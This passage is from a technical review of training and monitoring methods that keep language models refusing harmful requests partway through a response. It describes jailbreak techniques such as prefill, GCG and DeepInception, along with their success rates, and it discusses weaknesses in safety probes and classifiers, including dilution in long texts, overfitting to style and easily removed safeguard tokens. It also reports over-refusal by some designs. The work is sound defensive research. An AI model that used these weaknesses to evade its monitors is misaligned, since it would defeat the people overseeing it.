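It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the worst position, because the main experiments don't include a model trained on randomly chosen insertions. Worst-insertion training cut GCG's attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.5% to 2.5%, but that comparison is with the original model. Some of the improvement might come from the additional refusal data, regardless of where the harmful text was inserted.

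### Changing probabilities and hidden states directly

Two other approaches don't use spliced text. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* attributes shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens at later positions, and proposes a method called targeted completion to finish the training. The method first looks for "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most of them are punctuation, line breaks and other formatting.

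The researchers began by lowering the logits of these tokens during generation, in proportion to the gap between the two models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the ASR of a four-token prefill attack from 47.5% to 0.2%. However, it meant running both models at once, so they turned the idea into a training loss:

L = KL(teacher, student) + w · Σ (student's logit for v)²

The sum covers the 100 tokens v that the base model favours most strongly over the aligned one, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The teacher's logits are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates the changes made by safety training. For example, if a refusal word has a logit of 3 in the aligned model and 1 in the base model, its logit in the teacher is 3.4. The KL term keeps the student close to this teacher on maths problems, and the penalty applies to harmful requests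 and answers from HEx-PHI.

Training this way cut the ASR of prefill attacks on AdvBench requests, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues' recovery examples did almost as well, at 0.8%. The paper's main results don't include that comparison for the other three models, where one method had more room to beat the other. None of its benchmarks for side effects measures over-refusal.

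The explanation is weaker than the results. Probabilities add up to one, so when safety training makes some tokens more likely, it must make others less likely, and those others are base-favored by definition. The paper reports more of them in the first few positions of a harmful response (about 45) than later on (about 35), even though safety training has its greatest effect in those first positions. Base-favored tokens could therefore be a sign that the training worked. The penalty is also imprecise, because penalizing the square of a logit pulls it towards zero, which lowers positive logits but raises negative ones.

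*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method, an alternative to refusal training, that aims to interrupt harmful text as the model writes it. The researchers trained models so that their hidden states on harmful text would no longer resemble the original ones, while their hidden states on a separate "retain" set stayed the same. When they gave the altered Llama-3-8B-Instruct a harmful opening, its hidden states often became much larger. They suggested using a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, to detect this and stop the response with a message to the user. Leaving refusals out of the retain set made the model more robust but less capable.

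Within two months, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, challenged the claims of robustness. They noted that many alternatives to adversarial training, which trains a model against attacks, had later failed under rigorous evaluation. For this topic, circuit breakers now matter mainly as an early attempt to act on harm partway through a response.

### Learning from the model's own responses

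In most of these recipes, the harmful text comes from another model and might not resemble anything the model being trained would write. On-policy training avoids this by letting the model write its own responses and correcting them.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, train a model (the student) using a frozen copy of it as the teacher. The student answers a request. The teacher then reads the request and answer with an extra instruction, which encourages refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. At every token of the answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student never sees the extra instruction, so it has to learn to behave as though it had.

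The method depends on an instruction that makes the teacher safer. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each turned an unsafe answer from the frozen copy into a safe one. They then trained three models with each of three instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, the more often an instruction had worked on the teacher, the less harmful the student became.

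A designer also has to choose how to measure the gap between teacher and student. Suppose there are two possible next words, and the teacher gives the refusal word a probability of 0.99 while the student gives it 0.5. The forward KL divergence, which is weighted by the teacher's probabilities, is about 0.64. Swapping the two models gives the reverse KL divergence, which is about 1.61 because it puts more weight on words that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which uses a similar design with a written safety policy as the teacher's instruction, uses reverse KL for this reason. Fu and colleagues use an equal mixture of the two.

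In tests of prefill attacks using 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 37.3% to zero on Qwen3-1.7B, from 13.0% to zero on Qwen3-8B, and from 53.2% to 3.6% on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Results on PAIR were mixed. On Qwen3-8B, its ASR was 12.8%, compared with 8.6% after supervised finetuning on a fixed set of safe responses written by the same model. Over-refusal was lower than with supervised finetuning on four of the five models tested. The exception, Qwen3-1.7B, refused 20.8% of the harmless prompts in one test set, up from none before training.

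Although the loss covers every token, late tokens may get little training. Fu and colleagues found that the gap between teacher and student was greatest in the first ten tokens and declined after the 30th. As with preference training, the student can be trained on late recovery only while it still writes harmful text, and it soon stops doing so.

Even then, the teacher may not produce a safe continuation. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, let the student write the start of an unsafe response and had the teacher take over. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher managed to make the response safe. This is expected, since the teacher is the same model with an extra instruction and also tends to continue what is already there. Late in a response, the student may therefore be copying a teacher that is continuing the unsafe response.

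Liu and colleagues respond by limiting the length of the student's answers. They choose from 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens, taking the longest at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of responses. In one training run, the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens after 50 of the 200 steps. They also compared this with fixed limits on Qwen3-1.7B, measuring the average share of harmful requests that the model handled safely:

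| Limit on training responses | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 80.3% |
| 128 tokens | 84.2% |
| 512 tokens | 85.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 82.8% |
| Adjusted during training | 86.1% |

Later tokens help, but the benefit is modest, and a long limit from the start is worse than a moderate one.

Most tokens can be left out of the training. Liu and colleagues trained only on positions where the teacher and student disagreed and the teacher's preferred word suggested a change of course, a check for danger or a risk. This left about seven tokens per response instead of about 650. Combined with the adjustable limit, it raised the share of safe responses to 91.2%, while over-refusal barely changed, at 6.2%.

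Neither study shows whether a model can return to refusal from deep inside a response. The prefill attacks in Fu and colleagues' tests act near the beginning of a response, and Liu and colleagues' main benchmarks contain no forced openings. A model might do very well on both and still continue from 500 tokens of harmful text. Training on spliced examples has more direct evidence for recovery deep inside a response, even though the on-policy methods are newer.

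### Harmless requests and coherent writing

In the recipes that splice harmful text into a response, the request is harmful as well. A model could therefore achieve a low training loss by recognising the request and returning to refusal whatever the response contains, without learning to notice when the response becomes harmful. That would be enough for the embezzlement question, but not for the novelist's scene, where the request gives no reason to refuse. Yuan and colleagues' encouraging results on the code attack are the closest thing to evidence on the novelist's case, but the request in a code attack is still harmful, though disguised.

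The harmless half of the data has the opposite gap. Its ordinary requests and answers give the model little practice at continuing past a phrase like "fake expense reports" when the shop owner needs to know about them. Borderline questions such as those in XSTest help train the decision to start answering. To train the decision to continue, a developer would also want long, harmless answers with alarming passages in the middle, and some harmless requests whose answers turn dangerous and then stop.

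Training a model to reverse suddenly may also affect how it writes. Qi and colleagues describe their own examples as "not even coherent in natural language", and a model that learns to break off mid-sentence is learning to ignore the context that normally keeps its prose coherent. The measured declines are small so far. Training on recovery examples reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Decoupled Refusal Training reduced Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score on the same test from 97.8% to 94.3%, and its score on a set of maths problems from 91.6% to 89.0%. But these tests use ordinary requests and undisturbed responses, so they wouldn't detect a model that abandons a crime novel halfway through a chapter.

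Even if a model returns to refusal at the right moment, the harmful text it has already written stays in the response unless the model can withdraw it, for example with a special reset token. Further finetuning can also weaken a model's learned ability to recover.

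## Training in an explicit safety verdict

A model trained on recovery examples never outputs a judgement of whether its response is safe. Its decision is spread across the probabilities of all tokens, such as "sorry" and "first", so software can't easily read it or act on it. In a 2025 ICML paper, Li and Kim instead trained a model to produce an explicit safety verdict on the request and update it as the response grows. This is the most direct attempt to have the model make a fresh choice at each generation step, as their hypothesis requires.

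### The case for a separate signal

Li and Kim argue that safety training teaches a model too many things at once. The examples that teach refusal also teach tone, style and phrasing, which dilutes the safety signal.

As evidence, they measured uncertainty in the next-token predictions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 under three conditions: a plain harmful request, a prefill attack, and DeepInception, a nested attack that hides the request inside layers of fiction and needs only ordinary access. Their main measure was entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy is about 0.10, and if both have 0.5, it is 0.69. Over the first 100 tokens of the response, entropy was lowest for plain requests and highest for the nested attack.

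The models were less certain under attack, but the experiment doesn't show why. A refusal is a stock phrase in which each word is easy to predict, while a story can continue in many ways, so entropy would probably rise even if tone and style had no effect. A better test would vary the amount of style training and measure the effect on refusal. A trained classifier could still be useful, whatever made the original signal weak.

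### Training the [CLS] token

The design borrows from BERT, an older language model suited to classifying text. Li and Kim put a special token, [CLS], at the start of every input. A small extra layer, the classification head, turns the token's final hidden state into a probability that the text is safe. The model could classify the text at its last ordinary token instead, but that token would then have to serve both classification and writing, and might do both worse.

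In an ordinary language model, a token at the very start has nothing before it to read. [CLS] therefore has its own attention rules, which differ between the two phases of training:

| Phase | [CLS] attends to | Tokens that attend to [CLS] |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All other tokens | None |
| Supervised finetuning | The request | The response |

During pretraining, the model learns to classify text without changing how it predicts words. During finetuning, the response can start to use the verdict. The finetuning rule also prevents response tokens from picking up information about the later tokens that the model is supposed to predict, which could happen if [CLS] and the response attended to each other.

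The loss in both phases has the same form:

L = L(text) + λ · L(verdict)

L(text) is the usual loss for predicting tokens, and L(verdict) is −log p, where p is the probability the head gives to the correct label. Li and Kim set λ, the weight on L(verdict), to 0.01 in pretraining and to 0.1 or 0.01 in finetuning. When λ is 0.01, even a bad verdict with a p of 0.01 adds only about 0.05 to the loss. The small weight is meant to keep classification from interfering with the model's ability to write.

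Li and Kim pretrained on Wikipedia for three passes, with safe and unsafe labels from a guard model, Llama3-Guard. The finetuning data contained 29,600 examples, half of them malicious. All the malicious requests came from Alert, and the benign ones came from two general instruction datasets, LIMA and Alpaca. The responses to malicious requests were refusals that included a reason.

### Checking while the model writes

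When a request arrives, the system works as follows:

1. [CLS] attends to the request, and the head gives an initial verdict.
2. If the verdict is malicious, the software inserts "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and the model completes the sentence. From then on, [CLS] attends to the request and the first r1 tokens of the response.
3. If the verdict is benign, the model starts to answer. At each check the software recomputes [CLS], which now attends only to the latest r2 tokens and no longer to the request.
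4. If the verdict changes to malicious, the software records that position as the transition point, S. [CLS] then attends to the tokens from S − r2 to S + r3.
5. If the verdict stays malicious for τ checks in a row, the software inserts the same refusal opening, and the model explains why it has stopped.

Li and Kim set r1, r2 and r3 to 10 and τ to no more than 3. Response tokens also attend to [CLS] throughout, so a change in its hidden state can affect the model's word choice before the software inserts anything.

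Suppose the novelist's scene about the bookkeeper is checked after every token, with τ set to 3. The request is harmless, so the initial verdict is benign and the model begins the story. If the bookkeeper then starts giving usable instructions for fraud, the verdict might first turn malicious at token 240, based on tokens 231 to 240. Token 240 becomes the transition point. The next two checks cover tokens 230 to 241 and 230 to 242. If both verdicts are malicious, the refusal opening follows token 242. If either is benign, the count starts again and the story continues.

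The wider window at step 4 is meant to prevent false alarms. When the shop owner's answer mentions "fake expense reports", a few more words should show that the answer is about catching a thief. But with these settings, only two more tokens arrive before the third verdict, and they might form a single word. The suspicious phrase stays in the window the whole time, so the same mistake may produce all three malicious verdicts.

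This also means r3 can't affect the decision when the software checks every token, because the refusal arrives long before the window reaches S + 10. The r1 setting can't affect it either, because it applies only after the model has begun to refuse. Li and Kim tried values of 10, 20 and 30 for each setting and got results identical to two decimal places. They suggest that both settings help prevent false alarms, but their tests of these settings didn't measure false alarms.

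### Results

Li and Kim applied the method to the Llama-2-7B base model and compared it with three others: the same base model with ordinary supervised finetuning on the same data, that model with additional preference training by DPO, and Meta's own Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack success rates (ASRs) were:

| Attack | Requests | Finetuned | Finetuned + DPO | Meta's chat model | With [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
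| None | AdvBench | 1.15% | 1.5% | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| None | HEx-PHI | 3.33% | 4.24% | 2.73% | 0.3% |
| Prefill | AdvBench | 92.7% | 12.12% | 39.62% | 0.4% |
| Prefill | HEx-PHI | 92.73% | 21.52% | 60.91% | 1.2% |
| GCG | HarmBench | 41.0% | 14.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | AdvBench | 13.08% | 0.77% | 61.3% | 0.77% |
| DeepInception | AdvBench | 38.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% | 2.0% |
| Decoding | MaliciousInstruct | 98.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 0.0% |
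| Decoding | AdvBench | 89.0% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 0.0% |

AutoDAN, like GCG, searches automatically for a prompt that undermines refusal. Li and Kim's method has its clearest advantage against prefill attacks and GCG. Against the other attacks, DPO did as well or slightly better, though it used an extra preference dataset. Li and Kim also report ASRs below 0.5% for all four models on disguised requests from Alert, but three of the four were trained on Alert requests, so that test is easy for them.

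The method did only slightly better than recovery examples against prefill attacks. For forced openings of 5 to 40 tokens, its ASRs ranged from 0.9% to 2.7%, compared with 2.8% to 4.5% in Qi and colleagues' own results. The longest opening in this comparison was 40 tokens, so these figures don't measure recovery after 500 or 2,500 tokens.

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 started with higher attack success rates. On AdvBench, its rate fell from 42.31% to 0.19% with no attack, from 92.12% to 0.4% under a prefill attack and from 82% to 10% under DeepInception. In one of the remaining failures, the model wrote a nested story that gave step-by-step instructions for mail fraud.

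These attack success rates may be a little low, because GPT-4 re-examined only the outputs that Llama3-Guard had already flagged. An attacker with the weights could also make GCG a harder test by searching for text that both keeps the verdict benign and undermines refusal.

The training did no serious damage to general ability. Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, went from 41.09% to 41.77%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 59.1% to 58.2%. An appendix gives the same figures as results with [CLS] removed, so they don't show whether the checks affect ordinary answers. The main results don't include an over-refusal rate.

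Removing [CLS] removes the protection. Without the token, the Llama model's ASR on plain AdvBench requests was 1.15%, the same as with ordinary finetuning. Anyone running a downloaded copy can leave the token out, so the method suits a company that hosts its own model better than one that releases the weights.

### How much the later checks add

Li and Kim removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Skipping the pretraining phase raised the attack success rate (ASR) only slightly, so a developer could add [CLS] during finetuning alone. The ASR also rose when they let [CLS] attend to the whole request and response instead of a short window, and when they stopped inserting the refusal opening.

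They also compared four schedules for the checks:

- once, at the start;
- every ten tokens;
- often at first, then less and less until the checks stop;
- after every token.

Checking after every token requires computing one additional token for each token of the response. The tapering schedule did about as well with less than 0.2 additional tokens per response token, which is the basis for the paper's claim of under 0.2 times overhead.

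The single check is the most informative schedule. In the paper's plots, no schedule has an ASR above roughly 5%, with or without a prefill attack, whereas ordinary finetuning left the ASR of prefill attacks at nearly 93%. Judging the request once therefore accounts for almost all of the improvement. This makes sense because the requests in AdvBench and HEx-PHI are openly harmful, and a forced opening doesn't change them. The single check is a useful defence, but its low ASR isn't evidence that the model can change its decision partway through a response.

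DeepInception should be a better test, since the request looks like a creative writing task. Li and Kim varied τ, the number of malicious verdicts needed in a row, and recorded the average position at which the model recognised the attack and stopped:

| τ | Average stopping position | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 2% |
| 2 | 9.59 | 6% |
| 3 | 12.82 | 6% |
| 4 | 19.28 | 14% |
| 5 | 21.68 | 14% |

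With τ set to 1, the alarm usually came within the first token or two, before the story could have contained anything harmful. The verdict may depend on the style of the request. If so, it might also stop a harmless story. The 2% in the main results matches only this setting, which Li and Kim warn makes false alarms more likely. They describe the 2% as a single failure, which implies about 50 prompts, so the difference between 2% and 6% is only two prompts.

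Under this attack, the head's probability was often close to 0.5, the cutoff below which the system treats text as malicious. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1 raised the attack success rate from 6% to 66% and delayed the average stop to token 221. The experiments didn't include a cutoff above 0.5.

Only one of their experiments pairs a harmless request with a response that turns harmful. They asked a model how to learn cooking and, at the tenth token, inserted a sentence announcing instructions for killing someone. They had switched off the refusal opening, so [CLS] could influence the model only through attention. [CLS] still changed the response, and giving it more weight strengthened the effect. The experiment is close to the novelist's case and the result is encouraging, but the paper describes the effect without giving a success rate.

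### When the checks stop

Li and Kim built the method because they thought recovery examples neglected harm late in a response, but under their preferred tapering schedule, the checks eventually stop. In a 500-token answer, a budget of 0.2 allows at most 100 checks, most of them early. If the bookkeeper's instructions come after the last check, the software can't insert a refusal. Their comparison of schedules couldn't have revealed this problem because it used only plain requests and prefill attacks, where the danger is present from the start.

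*ForeSight* (2026) offers some support for relying on early information. It trained a classifier on the hidden state of the first response token and applied it to later tokens without retraining. The classifier still predicted harmfulness on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but it became less accurate at later positions on Qwen3-8B. These results seem to justify checking less often as a response goes on, but not stopping. Checking every ten tokens throughout the response adds only about 0.1 tokens per response token.

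A different design makes the schedule unnecessary. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained models to predict a special "red flag" token at any point in a harmful response. One term of their loss raises the probability of the red flag at every position up to a randomly chosen point in a harmful answer, and the other two keep the model close to its original behaviour after the flag and on harmless conversations. The model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, so the operator can monitor the red flag's probability without extra computation. An alarm threshold of 0.001 or 0.01, depending on the model, stopped nearly all prefill attacks and repeated sampling attempts on three models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters.

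Xhonneux and colleagues also tested conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens in which a harmful request followed several harmless turns. The signal didn't weaken with length, but the harm in that test still starts with the request. A version trained with the red flag only at the first position of the response did equally well against prefill and sampling attacks. Like the single check in Li and Kim's experiment, this suggests that checking later in the response doesn't improve results on the usual attack tests.

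Other designs get a verdict at each step without training a new token. *Any-Depth Alignment* reads the verdict from tokens that already mark the assistant's turn. *Memory-Augmented Knowledge Fusion with Safety-Aware Decoding for Domain-Adaptive Question Answering* (2025) checks the average hidden state of the context before the model writes, then checks the current token at every step. Each check that flags a problem lowers the logits of unsafe continuations, which steers the model gradually, and the effect doubles when both checks flag one.

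### Short windows and inherited labels

After a benign initial verdict, [CLS] attends to only ten tokens of the response and none of the request. The bookkeeper's instructions and the shop owner's answer could contain the same ten tokens. Harm can also build up over a passage even if no short stretch is alarming, for example if each paragraph of the novel supplies one step of the fraud.

*Safe responses matter* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, argues that harmfulness is a property of a whole output and that a harmful output can consist mostly of harmless tokens. The paper therefore trains its classifier with one label per output, and the classifier learns how much weight to give each part.

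Longer windows didn't help Li and Kim. Under the DeepInception attack, raising the window length r2 from 10 tokens to 20 increased the attack success rate from 6% to 16%, and a window of 30 gave 14%. A few harmful words may have less influence on the verdict when harmless storytelling surrounds them. The classifier may also be poorly prepared for longer stretches of a response, because it attended only to requests during finetuning. It would be worth fixing this, perhaps by training on responses whose labels change partway through, before concluding that short windows are better.

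The verdict can be no better than the labels used to train it. In their evaluation, Li and Kim had GPT-4 re-examine flagged outputs because Llama3-Guard sometimes flagged text for sensitive keywords regardless of its meaning. Yet they used Llama3-Guard for all the labels in the pretraining phase. In finetuning, the label depended on which dataset a request came from, so the classifier could do well by recognising the style of the Alert dataset.

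*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) adds a "safety bit" to the middle of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. An added module reads the whole prompt and sets the bit to 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, and the later layers write a helpful answer or a refusal accordingly. The training data includes each of 9,000 harmless prompts twice, once with the bit at 1 and a helpful answer, and once with the bit at 0 and a refusal. Only the bit differs between the two inputs, so the model learns to follow it even when it wrongly marks a harmless prompt as unsafe. In a test, forcing the bit to 0 made the model refuse every prompt.

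The classifier that sets the bit was trained on 18,000 safe prompts from one dataset and 18,000 unsafe prompts from another, and it separated the two almost perfectly on held-out examples. On XSTest, the model with the classifier refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only 32.8% of the safe ones, while the original model answered 94.8% of them. The model with the classifier also refused "How can I kill a Python process?", a routine programming question. The average ASR across three sets of harmful questions fell from 24.1% to 2.2%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 36.1% to 24.0%.

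Feng and colleagues set the bit once, from the prompt, and keep it fixed for the whole response. Later text therefore can't turn a refusal into compliance, but if the answer to a harmless request becomes dangerous, the verdict stays "safe". Their model is the closest 2026 successor to the [CLS] design, but it drops the re-evaluation that made that design interesting.

No one seems to have independently replicated the [CLS] method, and Li and Kim tested it on only two models, both from 2023 and with about 7 billion parameters. A useful replication would use a current model and harmless requests whose answers turn dangerous after several hundred tokens. It would also need long, harmless answers full of alarming phrases to measure how often the checks interrupt them.

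## Reading a verdict from the model's hidden states

Using the [CLS] token or the red flag token requires retraining the model, but *Any-Depth Alignment* gets a verdict without changing the weights.

Chat software adds a short fixed sequence of tokens, the assistant header, after a user's request to mark where the model's response begins. Safety training gives the model many examples of refusing straight after this header. The researchers found that inserting the header again partway through a harmful response often makes the model refuse there too.

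### Reopening the assistant's turn

A check works as follows:

1. After a set number of tokens, the software makes a temporary branch of the response. The branch reuses the attention results that the model has stored for earlier tokens (the "KV cache"), so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again.
2. The software adds the assistant header to the end of the branch.
3. In the "rethinking" version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens on the branch, and the software looks for a refusal among them. In the linear probe version, the model writes nothing, and a probe classifies the hidden state of one header token, such as the word "assistant".
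4. If the check finds a refusal or the probe reports harm, the software ends the response. Otherwise it deletes the branch, and the response carries on from where it was.

A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score s. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability of harm.

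The researchers tested both versions with the long prefill attacks that defeat undefended models. The probe reported harm almost 100% of the time at every depth up to 2,500 tokens, on every model whose hidden states they could read. These were the refusal rates for Gemma-2-9b-it after 500 tokens of harmful text, counting an alarm from the probe as a refusal:

| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
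|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on recovery examples | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Header with lookahead | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Header with probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

False alarms were rare. On the same model, the probe wrongly stopped 0.4% of responses to XSTest, 1.8% on a set of hard reasoning problems called BBH, and no more than 0.3% on six other ordinary benchmarks. These figures don't include Gemma's own refusals. Gemma refused 14.0% of the XSTest questions without the probe, which can't prevent those refusals because it can only stop responses.

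Each probe check took about 25 milliseconds and used 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the response was. A guard model of similar size took almost 500 milliseconds and used 938 megabytes to judge a 10,000-token response. A probe check takes about as much work as writing one token, so checking every 25 tokens adds roughly 4% to the work of writing. The lookahead version takes more work and can add up to 20% with a check every 100 tokens.

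The lookahead version does have the advantage of not needing access to hidden states. Anthropic doesn't expose them for Claude Sonnet 4, so the researchers imitated the header by opening another assistant turn after the harmful text. This raised the model's refusal rate to at least 90% at every depth they tested.

### Why the injected token is more informative

Probes on header tokens reached more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out examples. The same kind of classifier did substantially worse in every model family when it skipped the header and probed the last token the model had written. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap widened as the response went on. The header states for harmful and harmless responses moved further apart, while the states of the written tokens became more mixed.

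A plausible reason is that a written token's hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token, which changes from position to position. After "fake expense", for example, the model mainly needs to predict "reports". The word "assistant" is the same in every example, so differences between its hidden states can only come from the text before it. That can't be the whole explanation, because a newline is also the same in every example, and injecting one gave a much weaker signal. The header's role in the chat format seems to matter too, since it marks where the model has learned to decide how to respond.

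The researchers also found that internal features of Gemma-2 they associated with refusal were barely active during a harmful continuation but became active at the injected header. This fits the explanation, but the example involves only one prompt, and the tool that identified the features was trained on the pretrained model, not the chat model.

Immediately after the request, before the model had written anything, the harmful and harmless cases were hard to tell apart, even at the header. The probe therefore works best once there is some harmful text to detect.

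### What the probe may have learned

The probe's accuracy of above 99.5% may partly reflect its training data. The training set contained 20,000 harmless conversations from two public collections and 10,000 harmful ones. The researchers cut every response to 500 tokens and took a hidden state every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples. All the harmful responses came from the misaligned GPT model that also supplied the text for the prefill attacks. That model tends to open by promising an exhaustive and highly detailed guide, so a probe could do well in both training and testing partly by recognising its style.

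In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but they often missed most of the harmful prompts in other datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained with one harmful dataset recognised 41.7% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, and a probe trained with another recognised 15.2%. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless, for example changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these prompts as harmful. They also classified 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest as harmful.

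The evidence for the header probe is stronger than that. Its 0.4% on XSTest suggests that it doesn't just react to frightening words. The researchers also tested it against GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP (a relative of PAIR that explores many rewordings at once). With a check every 25 tokens, the average attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 76.5% to 2.0% for Gemma-2-9b-it and from 95.0% to 5.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The highest rate for any single attack was 16%, for GCG on Qwen. In these tests the model under attack writes the harmful text itself, so the probe must be detecting more than the prose of a single GPT model.

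The results don't include the reverse test, in which the probe reads harmless text in the misaligned model's style. The probe might therefore stop the shop owner from receiving an exhaustive and highly detailed guide to spotting fake expense reports.

### Verdicts from ordinary tokens

If written tokens carry such a muddled signal, probes that read them ought to fail. Some of the newer ones don't.

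*ForeSight* uses the hidden state of the first response token to forecast whether the whole response will be harmful. It first trains a linear classifier at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and keeps only the numbers in the hidden state whose weights are not close to zero. It then groups numbers that rise and fall together and averages each group. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 and improved accuracy. A small neural network makes the final prediction.

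In *ForeSight*, a first-token classifier still works at later tokens, though less well on Qwen3-8B. This seems to contradict *From Shallow to Deep*, where a forced opening made a similar classifier almost useless. The results may differ because the models in *ForeSight* wrote their responses without interference. A classifier that uses the start of a response to predict how it will end should be less accurate when someone has changed the start.

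The signal is also less reliable on new datasets. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on four others, the average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as the best) ranged from about 42 to 59 for Llama, compared with 64 to 79 when they tested on the training dataset. The operator also can't use a forecast from the first word to detect that the novelist's fourth paragraph has become dangerous.

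*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a probe that comes closer to what the novelist's case requires. It gives every response token a safety score, using hidden states from three layers, and the team has adapted it to 29 open models. The team also built a benchmark, SingStreamBench, to test timing. Some examples contain a harmful request followed by a safe refusal, which the probe should not flag. Others have a long safe opening before the harmful content starts.

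On the 210 manually checked examples, the best probe had a token-level AUC of 0.96, meaning it would score a random harmful token above a random safe one 96% of the time. The best guard model that reads text as it arrives had an AUC of 0.89. However, the examples of late harm appear to start from harmful requests, so even this benchmark seems to include no innocent request that leads to a harmful response.

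The strongest results on ordinary tokens come from a much larger model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Reflection AI's Beam-501B-A23B, which they use as an agent. The probe updates a small memory at every token, so each score reflects earlier text as well as the current token. Its training data contains over a million labelled chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. If a user asks for help with an attack and the model refuses, the request is labelled harmful and the refusal safe.

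This probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test conversations and raised at least one false alarm in 5.44% of the harmless conversations, which were deliberately difficult. Kimi K3, a large language model that classified the text one chunk at a time, detected 72.7% of harmful chunks at a comparable setting. The probe raised a false alarm in 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

With 10,000 labelled chunks, the probe with memory did about as well as one that judged each token separately, but it outperformed that probe as the training set grew. This may explain the disagreement with *Any-Depth Alignment*, which tested written tokens one at a time with a linear probe. Each written token might carry only a poor signal, which a classifier can still use by accumulating evidence across tokens. For a developer without a million labelled chunks, the header looks like the easier place to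 start.

The probe still missed a larger share of the model's harmful responses than of users' harmful requests. When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam, most alarms came before the answer had begun. The alarms cut the estimated attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but much of that reduction came from detecting harmful requests. As with the [CLS] experiments, the result is weaker evidence that the probe can detect a response that changes course.

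### Combining scores over a long text

A probe that scores every token needs a rule for combining those scores into one decision. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that the choice of rule can determine whether the probe works. They trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long ones.

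Suppose a 10,000-token text contains ten harmful tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is about −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless text. Using the highest score instead would detect the harm, but a single harmless token with a high score would cause a false alarm, and longer texts contain more such tokens.

An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, so that an important token is less likely to be lost in the average. If aⱼ is the learned weight on token j and sⱼ is its score, the result is Σaⱼsⱼ / Σaⱼ. But enough harmless tokens can still outweigh the important one. If one token has a weight of 148 and 100,000 others each have a weight of 1, the important token has only about 0.15% of the total weight.

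Kramár and colleagues preferred to calculate this weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest. These were some of their results on long prompts:

| How the probe combines scores | Attacks missed | False alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
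| Highest single-token scores, from an attention probe | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Highest ten-token weighted average | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The moving average in the third row gives half its weight to the current token and half to the previous running average, so one unusual token can still have a large effect. An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.34% of attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

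Designers of probes that monitor responses face the same choice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, averages scores over a sliding window so that one odd token can't get a whole response flagged as harmful. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) goes further and requires several windows to support a harmful verdict. It reports that rules based on the highest token score tend to be triggered by isolated keywords. Such a rule could wrongly flag the answer to the shop owner, which has to mention fake expense reports.

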